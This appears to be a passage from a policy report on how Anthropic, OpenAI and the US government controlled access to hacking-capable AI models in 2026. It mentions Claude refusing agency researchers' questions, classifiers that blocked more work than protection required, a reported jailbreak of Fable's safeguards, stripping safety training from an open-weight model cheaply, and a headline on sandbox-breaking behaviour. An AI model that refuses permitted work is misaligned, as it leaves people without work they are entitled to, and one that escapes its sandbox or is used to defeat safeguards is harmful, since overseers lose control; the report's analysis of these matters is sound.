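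This danger is real but smaller than it was with the Stationers. The bills do not limit how many companies may make DNA, and small suppliers can use free software to do much of the screening. Support also extends well beyond companies that would sell more DNA. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 3, 2026) calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories include biologists, security experts and former White House officials, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These three men's companies limit some biological uses of their own AI models, but the cost of this law would fall mainly on DNA suppliers, so their signatures are weaker evidence of willingness to accept regulation than the suppliers' signatures are.

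## Anthropic, OpenAI and restricted access to AI models in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began limiting the hacking abilities of their newest AI models to users they had approved. Like the first DNA companies to screen their orders, they had no legal duty to do this. Lawyers at the firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the company that built such a model could largely decide whether to release it, but that shareholders and competitors could make it hard to hold one back. Anthropic started with about 50 partners. By autumn both companies had application systems with several levels of access and their own rules for people they refused.

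### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

OpenAI had already held back a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a cut-down version because it feared people would misuse the full one. The main worry was convincing fake news, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some researchers approved of the precaution and others dismissed it. OpenAI released the full model that November. GPT-2 could do very little by current standards, as Nature's *Too dangerous to release* points out, so the episode gave people a reason to doubt companies that later called their own products too dangerous.

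On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) mentions a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program for handling video. The model also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks.

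Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability to understand and modify complicated software. If that is right, rivals' models will gain the same skills as they get better at programming, whether or not the companies intend it.

At first outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic decided who could try the model. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that Mythos seemed to be a "big deal". Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that other security experts agreed its abilities mattered, but that some doubted the most alarming claims. Individual findings are easier to check than a general warning, since a maintainer who receives a report can see whether the flaw is real. Independent testing came later, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research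 group METR examined the model behind the November version, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its program for the first recipients Project Glasswing. The program's stated purpose was to let maintainers of important software find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Partners paid $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A review in which the model read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million tokens of analysis would have cost $375. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits toward these charges, as well as $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. If it had divided the full $100 million equally among the first 50 organizations, each would have received $2 million, enough for more than 5,000 such reviews.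 The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since they paid for its own service.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

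This criterion measures how much harm an attack on an organization would do, not how likely the organization's own staff are to misuse the model, which the security requirements have to address. It is a sensible way to choose whom to protect first, because when a large software vendor repairs its product, every hospital that uses the product becomes safer, including hospitals too small to qualify themselves. But the estimate of 100 million people is Anthropic's own, and a ruinous attack on a small organization with unusual software could affect far fewer people.

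The criterion also didn't explain why nobody in India was among the first recipients. The trade association Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide (The Tech Portal, *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The June expansion included Indian organizations, but Anthropic did not name them. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, pointed out that the restriction also left out cybersecurity start-ups in Anthropic's own city, San Francisco. Some of them presumably compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies that were launch partners.

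Admission to the program did not guarantee continued access. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that after a US export order in June, the early testers Dragos and Cisco kept Mythos Preview while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. Later that month, the government let more than 100 American organizations use the newer Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

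Some participants reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). One of them, the consulting firm Booz Allen, said a single analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. These are the participants' own figures, and Anthropic has not said how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

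According to Nature, some people reportedly gained unauthorized access to Mythos within weeks of its launch. Anthropic can still cut off intruders because Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Urenco, by contrast, could not take back the centrifuge design that A. Q. Khan had copied. Anthropic would lose that control if someone stole the model itself.

### Fable and Mythos

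In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. Later that month it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to paying customers and had strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to users Anthropic had vetted. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed the same pattern. The 5.2 pair came out on November 9.

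Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that screen requests for signs of danger. The classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security work such as penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. An older or less capable Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company said the protection was just as strong. If both claims are true, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks added no protection.

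Anthropic had to withhold less because it paired the models. A novelist or an accountant loses almost nothing by using Fable, and the restriction mainly affects people who work in security or biology.

It also matters how much more Mythos can do than the models below it. Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them. Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards switched off, or about 150 fewer flaws. The models may have seen some of the flaws during training, so the test is weaker evidence of their ability to find new ones. But the results suggest that Anthropic is protecting the public mostly through safeguards on several models, and only partly by restricting access to one exceptional model.

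Commercial pressure has also changed the terms of access. When Anthropic launched version 5, it said it would keep customers' prompts to Fable and Mythos, and the replies, for 30 days to look for misuse. Business customers disliked this. Anthropic named the policy as a risk to its success, and in August OpenAI offered to keep no data. Less than a month later Anthropic announced a system that would let business customers store the records on their own servers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Automated checks still look for attacks and alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic's head of safeguards for the two models said the company would not be able to see the data itself.

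Celgene had no competitor for its restricted drugs, and Mylan accused it of making access harder than safety required. Anthropic has a strong competitor, which gives it a reason to make access easier, perhaps easier than is safe. The new storage system may be just as safe. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, in November, which made it answerable to outside shareholders.

The price has fallen too. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 for a million tokens read and $40 for a million written, so the review that cost $375 in April would cost $120. Help Net Security also reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code, without passing the vetting for security professionals. The product limits what they can ask the model to do, which reduces the risk, but they still get access to Mythos through a commercial contract.

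### OpenAI's programs

Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, told Nature that she expected Anthropic's decision to be the first of a series. Within about a week of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users only. The model refused fewer security requests than GPT-5.4 and could help analysts look for flaws in software without its source code. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI expanded its access program from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, a larger group than Anthropic had initially allowed to use Mythos.

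OpenAI also limited access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and chemistry that it announced on April 16, to trusted users because of the risk of misuse, according to *5 ways AI models are getting too risky*.

OpenAI then grouped its security products under the name Daybreak, which launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak now has two tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking fixes. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorized test attacks on systems.

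OpenAI withholds some functions of its general models from users without approval. Customers can use GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September, for ordinary work. If they ask Astra for help attacking their own network, its standard safeguards apply unless their organization has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue approval gets fewer refusals on two lesser models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra.

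The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval in addition to Red. OpenAI released it on November 5 and says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In a preview, the model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and worked on 948 in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites two accounts of the Linux work. CyberScoop reported that the model had developed attacks for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch reported that it had prepared patches for 948 potential flaws. TechCrunch put the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

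OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Ordinary OpenAI customers therefore do not have access to the company's better model for this work, whereas Fable users have the same model as Mythos users, but with more safeguards.

### Applying and being refused

An independent researcher who earns rewards by finding flaws in companies' software can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program by describing her work and submitting a photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it accepts her, she gets the lowest tier, Defense Access, which includes Mythos and covers analyzing malware and confirming that a flaw is real.

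She cannot use that tier to develop attack tools. She would need Red Team Access, which is open only to organizations. If she set up a firm without an established industry credential, she would have to wait until its registration was a year old and find at least two testers with recognized certificates. She would also need public information about the firm's services and a recent client reference or test report. A large company with its own team can instead provide its annual report or a security certificate, along with evidence of the team's work. Both kinds of organization must promise to run background checks and use tightly controlled devices.

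Like the DNA companies' reliance on a customer's institution, these requirements provide little information about the actual user, and they exclude skilled individuals, however well they can document their records. Anthropic does limit the risk by allowing each organization at most 75 users at this level.

The top tier, Specialized Access, is for people who test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. A foreign company that wants to test its own country's grid with the least restricted Claude therefore needs to satisfy an American company and, to some extent, American officials.

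OpenAI's criteria are less exact. The company considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A famous researcher can probably show that ability more easily than a newcomer who would use the model just as responsibly. OpenAI also says buying its services does not guarantee access.

An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and keeps any lower tier of access she qualified for. The published rules provide no appeal to anyone other than Anthropic. They also let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

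At OpenAI, an applicant who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks. The program is also unavailable in some regions.

In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had verified them instantly but OpenAI kept refusing them, even though the identity check had succeeded and a colleague on the same team had been accepted. Support replied that the program allowed no "retries or appeals". This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not give. But its verification has gone wrong at times. OpenAI has apologized for a technical error that led it to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue, and told them to reapply without promising to restore their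 access.

Both companies have some reason to keep quiet about refusals, because a detailed explanation could teach a criminal how to pass next time. An independent reviewer could still see the file and keep the details private. IBBIS already handles applications for the data from Microsoft's study of DNA screening. Without something similar, a refused applicant can't tell whether the company made a mistake or thinks she is dangerous.

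One critic, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to the checks banks run on their customers. A bank learns what is normal for each customer, looks for departures from it and gives riskier customers more scrutiny. Security work is difficult to monitor this way because legitimate testers do the same things as attackers. The critic is also unsure whether Anthropic wants to prevent attacks or to protect itself from lawsuits after one. Either motive could produce the same checks, but a company worried mainly about lawsuits would have less reason to care about the people it wrongly refused.

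### Was Mythos ever a commons?

The essay *The Gate and the Alembic* (2026), published the week of Anthropic's announcement, compares Project Glasswing to fencing a commons. Its author, who runs a small software company, accepts that Mythos is dangerous but objects to large corporations being the ones to get it. The essay invokes John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. At Davos in February 1996, Barlow presented *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told governments to "leave us alone".

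Some of the essay's facts are wrong or outdated. It says that open-source maintainers did not get access, but the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects, was a launch partner. Many of the 40 or more additional organizations also maintained software. The essay is right that this did not give every volunteer maintainer access. It puts the credits at over $100 million, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million. It also says the public got nothing, which was roughly true in April but not after Fable appeared in June.

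The essay also predicted that by the time the public got abilities like those of Mythos, businesses would have a better model that nobody else could use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out together and share an underlying model, so they do not quite fit the prediction. GPT-6 Cyber fits it better.

More basically, the comparison with a commons fails because Anthropic took away nothing that people already had when it withheld Mythos Preview. Villagers had grazed Otmoor for generations before it was fenced, and landless cattlemen in Texas had used the open range, but nobody outside Anthropic had used Mythos Preview before April 2026. The model was neither an open-access resource nor common property.

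A better version of the argument starts from the fact that companies train language models on huge amounts of public writing and code, much of it by volunteers who shared their work freely. Boyle warned against private control over material that had been in common use. But the cottagers on Otmoor lost their grazing, whereas anyone can still read and run the volunteers' code. Authors may have a fair claim to payment for their work, but that would not give every member of the public a right to a program that can break into hospitals' computer systems.

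Barlow's views also fit the essay's argument poorly. He objected to governments imposing law on people who had not agreed to it. Anthropic's refusal to sell a product is the kind of private decision he wanted governments to leave alone, at least as long as Anthropic does not ask the state to stop others from building the same thing. The Wyoming range he came from was not very open either, since cattlemen there kept others off public grazing land. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, distrust the frontier metaphor altogether because Americans have used the idea of a frontier open for the taking to excuse conquest and exploitation.

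The Wyoming checkerboard, where owning the private squares of land gave ranchers control over the public ones, is a closer parallel. Anthropic owns Mythos, but the flaws that Mythos finds are in other people's software. In April a Glasswing partner could have used it to find a flaw in a small competitor's program while the competitor had no comparable tool. *The Gate and the Alembic* also makes this point about competitive advantage, which is stronger than the point about the commons because it doesn't depend on the public ever having had a right to Mythos.

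The courts made the ranchers leave a way through. The equivalent for AI would be to let maintainers scan their own code with the restricted model, and to require anyone who finds a flaw in someone else's program to report it promptly. Since October, Defense Access has largely met the first requirement by letting open-source maintainers apply as individuals, although they still need Anthropic's approval.

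The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues from the history of the internet instead. He writes that powerful telecom and computing companies had every reason to build a closed network, and that the internet stayed open because particular people, such as Vint Cerf, chose to make it open. His argument does not depend on a commons having existed before, because it is about what people should build. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also warns about concentrated control.

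The internet is a good precedent for most uses of AI, but a weaker one for Mythos. A communication network becomes more useful to everyone as more people join, even though some are criminals. With a tool for breaking into computers, most of the benefit comes from the people who repair software, and each criminal who gets it increases the danger.

### What a head start is worth

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, attackers would have had an advantage for a while, even though maintainers would have had the same access, as Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute warned in Nature. An attacker who found a serious software flaw could have used it the same day, while a maintainer who found it would have had to confirm it, write and test a fix, publish it, and wait for millions of users to install it.

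Security researchers already follow a similar custom when they find a flaw by hand. They tell the maintainer privately and allow time for a fix before disclosing the flaw publicly. Project Glasswing did this on a far larger scale. Staggered release also has support from people who generally dislike regulating AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, seemed to accept the need for it with models like Mythos, according to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*.

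A head start ends when attackers get comparable capabilities, most likely from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that safeguards offer little protection at that point. It cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing. The developer of such a model can't monitor the downloaded copies, correct them or take them back.

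According to *The Gate and the Alembic*, the security expert Alex Stamos estimated in April that in about six months open-weight models would match Mythos at finding flaws. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without good safeguards. Stamos's six months ended in October, and the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast was the beginning of December.

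These were forecasts, and Anthropic had an interest in making its lead sound real and temporary. The public evidence since then is suggestive at best. In November, some security researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who used open-weight models without guardrails, as The Vanguard USA reported. That shows attackers have useful tools, but not that those tools equal Mythos Preview.

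Rivals could also shorten the lead by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic says people distill Claude on an industrial scale without permission, and that the protections in Fable 5.2 cut the data these people collect by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop distillation, since it helps competitors whatever they use it for.

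Defenders also have to repair flaws quickly, while they still have a lead over attackers. Participants reported 129,000 flaws over four months, or more than 1,000 a day. Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing them as the bottleneck, and it has started moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Without figures for repairs, nobody outside the program can tell how much of that lead was wasted. A flaw that has been listed for six months but not repaired is just as dangerous once attackers catch up, and the list itself would be valuable to them.

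The best evidence that the work is effective comes from Mozilla's Firefox browser. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said his team had spent the year strengthening Firefox with successive Claude models, and that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs. He works closely with Anthropic, but he is also accountable for Firefox's security.

Firefox also shows why finding and fixing flaws is hard to finish. In the autumn, after months of this work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the browser. Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Each better model exposes problems the last one missed, so defenders may need a new head start each time. The company controlling access could then justify restricting every new model, and the emergency measure would have no clear end point.

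In June, when it had admitted about 200 organizations, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Opening the lowest tier to individuals was therefore necessary for its plan to work, as well as fairer to them.

### Who should set the tiers

Several researchers had proposed ways of controlling access before Mythos appeared. Under what Toby Shevlane called structured access, a developer offers a powerful model only through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut people off. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommended releasing the most capable models in stages. Anthropic and OpenAI have largely put these ideas into practice, and each company makes the decisions itself.

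Toh and Jain would take those decisions away from the developer. Their proposal has three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A public body such as a national AI safety institute would rate each system on its capability, its ability to act without supervision, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The system's highest rating on any of these four criteria would determine its tier. A model with ordinary abilities would therefore go into the top tier if it could act for long periods without supervision. Anyone could use systems in the first tier, but access to those in the third would require a legitimate need and a record of who had used the system and how.

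The proposal would stop a company from being the only judge of how dangerous its product is. NIST will soon do something similar for DNA suppliers. A public body would find this harder with AI, because models change every few months and the body would need staff who understood them about as well as their developers do. A slow review could use up the time defenders need.

Public control would not necessarily give more people access, either. Toh and Jain's top tier is for vetted organizations and purposes, with separate provision for auditors and people who test models for safety. A researcher who works alone can now get Mythos from Anthropic for defensive work, but under Toh and Jain's plan she might have to join an organization first.

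## The US government's control over AI model access in 2026

In 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from defense work after the company refused to give the military unconditional use of its models. The government then began to influence who else could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models. It relied on procurement law, export controls, an executive order and private requests to companies, none of which rested on a law Congress had written for AI models.

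### The Pentagon dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms of use let the military analyze foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human deciding to. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the bans and could not directly see how the military used its models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

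In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

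On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

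About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, and signed the formal designations on March 3.

The department had a reasonable argument for unrestricted terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that a supplier of vital technology creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for military decisions. These are reasons to buy from another supplier, which nobody disputed the department could do, but they are much weaker reasons to stop a truck manufacturer with a defense contract from using Claude for its accounts.

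### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26 while the case continued, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. That court refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Its judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

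Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism of the government, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions that Anthropic was challenging. They had first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, but they largely abandoned that claim once it was clear that the company had no such access. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that was hostile to them in the press. Lin doubted that they really feared sabotage, because the department kept negotiating with Anthropic right after the designation and told it that the two sides were "very close".

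The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved unclear wording in the government's favor. They relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The judges also held that a supplier could be a risk under this statute without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent, as Lin had found that the statute in her case did.

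Differences between the statutes explain part of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about Hegseth's motive. The D.C. Circuit thought he had acted because contract talks failed, and saw no link between his decision and Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court was probably right that good intentions do not make a supplier reliable. A model that stops following instructions during an operation could get people killed, whatever its developer intended. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether, by this reasoning, the department might also call a logistics company a supply chain risk for refusing to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection.

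Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons later, since he announced the designation four days before formally making it. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Under the two rulings, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts and subcontracts, but it cannot forbid contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

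### The White House's objection in April

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's models, other agencies wanted Mythos, the newest one. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it in late April, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organizations access. The plan would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the news to the Wall Street Journal and to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg.

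The White House gave two reasons. It said that more users would mean more chances for misuse, which was a fair concern because outsiders had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. It also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own work. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint".

The reports mention no legal basis for the objection and no published decision, so the 70 organizations had nothing to appeal. The government was also a customer competing with them for the same computers. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest when it decided what KMS Fusion could publish while its own laboratories worked on laser fusion. The White House's objection at most delayed the expansion, because about five weeks later Anthropic admitted some 150 organizations, about twice as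 many as it had first proposed.

At the same time, the White House was considering an executive action that would let agencies work around the Pentagon's designation. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, told Axios that such exceptions were predictable. She said that when the government regulates through contracts, the agency that negotiates a contract effectively sets policy for all the others, which look for ways out if they dislike the result.

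### The executive order of June 2

An early draft of the executive order would have given the government formal authority to evaluate the most advanced models and required a 90-day review before release. Trump rejected it on May 21 because he thought it might weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web. On June 2 he signed a voluntary version, *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

Under the order, a company developing a model that is very good at hacking can ask the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test. If the model is covered, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before any other outside organization gets it. The company and the government then choose together which "trusted partners" will get early access, so that those partners can start protecting important systems.

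The order states that this part of it does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing AI models. It also includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A company that the government leaves off the list of trusted partners therefore cannot sue under the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this kind of review could help agencies identify dangerous abilities before a model's public release. It also warns that developers can decline to take part, that the review may be too short, and that hackers may target the information the government collects about models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, even though the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

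### The export directive of June 12

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to Constantin, the Commerce Department issued the directive.

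Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone, whom it did not name, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

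Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders had little besides its account to go on, because the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Before the launch, the US government had worked with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said they had spent thousands of hours on this without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. It added that every model on the market had narrow jailbreaks, and that if one justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

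The nationality rule also fitted the stated danger poorly, because a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. The government could reply that hostile states are the main threat and that the police can arrest criminals at home. That would justify some restrictions on foreigners, but hardly a ban on all of them. Export law was simply a tool the government had and could use quickly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

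Anthropic could ask officials to reconsider, but it had little chance of a quick hearing from anyone else. The Commerce Department usually issues export orders under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court.

The government relaxed the ban in stages. About two weeks after the directive, it cleared more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5. By July 14, it had lifted the ban altogether, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), and Fable was available to the public again. Gold also reported that the government's seemingly haphazard approach had led many in the industry to call for more consistent rules.

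### Allied governments and the European Union

As Anthropic described it, the June directive made no exception for allies. Dragos and Cisco, both American companies, kept access to Mythos Preview, while ENISA, an EU agency, lost it. Constantin concluded that access had depended on the export rule rather than on merit. The ban on foreign nationals also covered the British officials who had just helped test Fable's safeguards. When the government began clearing organizations for Mythos 5 in late June, it started with American ones.

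Shutting out allies also hurts Americans, because European hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. ENISA could have found a flaw that might then have been fixed on both sides of the Atlantic. In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner under the June order. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not answer, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

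The EU has gained new powers over AI models, but they do not solve this problem. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can tell the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

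The Commission can therefore help keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it cannot make an American company give ENISA a tool for everyday defensive work when the US government has told the company to withhold it. The Commission's powers come from a published law, though, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

### GPT-5.6 and the White House's denial

The administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Unlike the order Anthropic had received, a request needs no legal basis and leaves nothing for a court to review. OpenAI was free to refuse, but refusing would have been risky once the government had shown that it could shut down a competitor's models overnight.

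On July 17, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for their lists of partners, though the White House called participation voluntary.

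Both accounts could be partly true. The June order openly gives the government a part in choosing who gets a model early, which is different from approving the model's release. Outsiders cannot tell how much say the companies have in who gets early access. A company may also agree to a voluntary arrangement because it fears what the government will do if it refuses.

Gold Eagle, a program the White House launched on July 14, was set up to repair software, though Constantin described it as the government taking over these decisions. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon jointly run the program, which is the clearinghouse that the June order called for. AI companies, utilities and banks use it to avoid searching the same code twice, to check that reported flaws are real and to decide which to fix first. Anthropic had found that repairs were the bottleneck in Project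 Glasswing, so the program could make early access to models more useful. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that participation is voluntary and that the program does not change the separate process for reviewing new models. The White House would not name the companies involved.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for the June order in early August and decided not to publish it. Companies had commented on a draft. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, so the companies essentially have to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on September 10.

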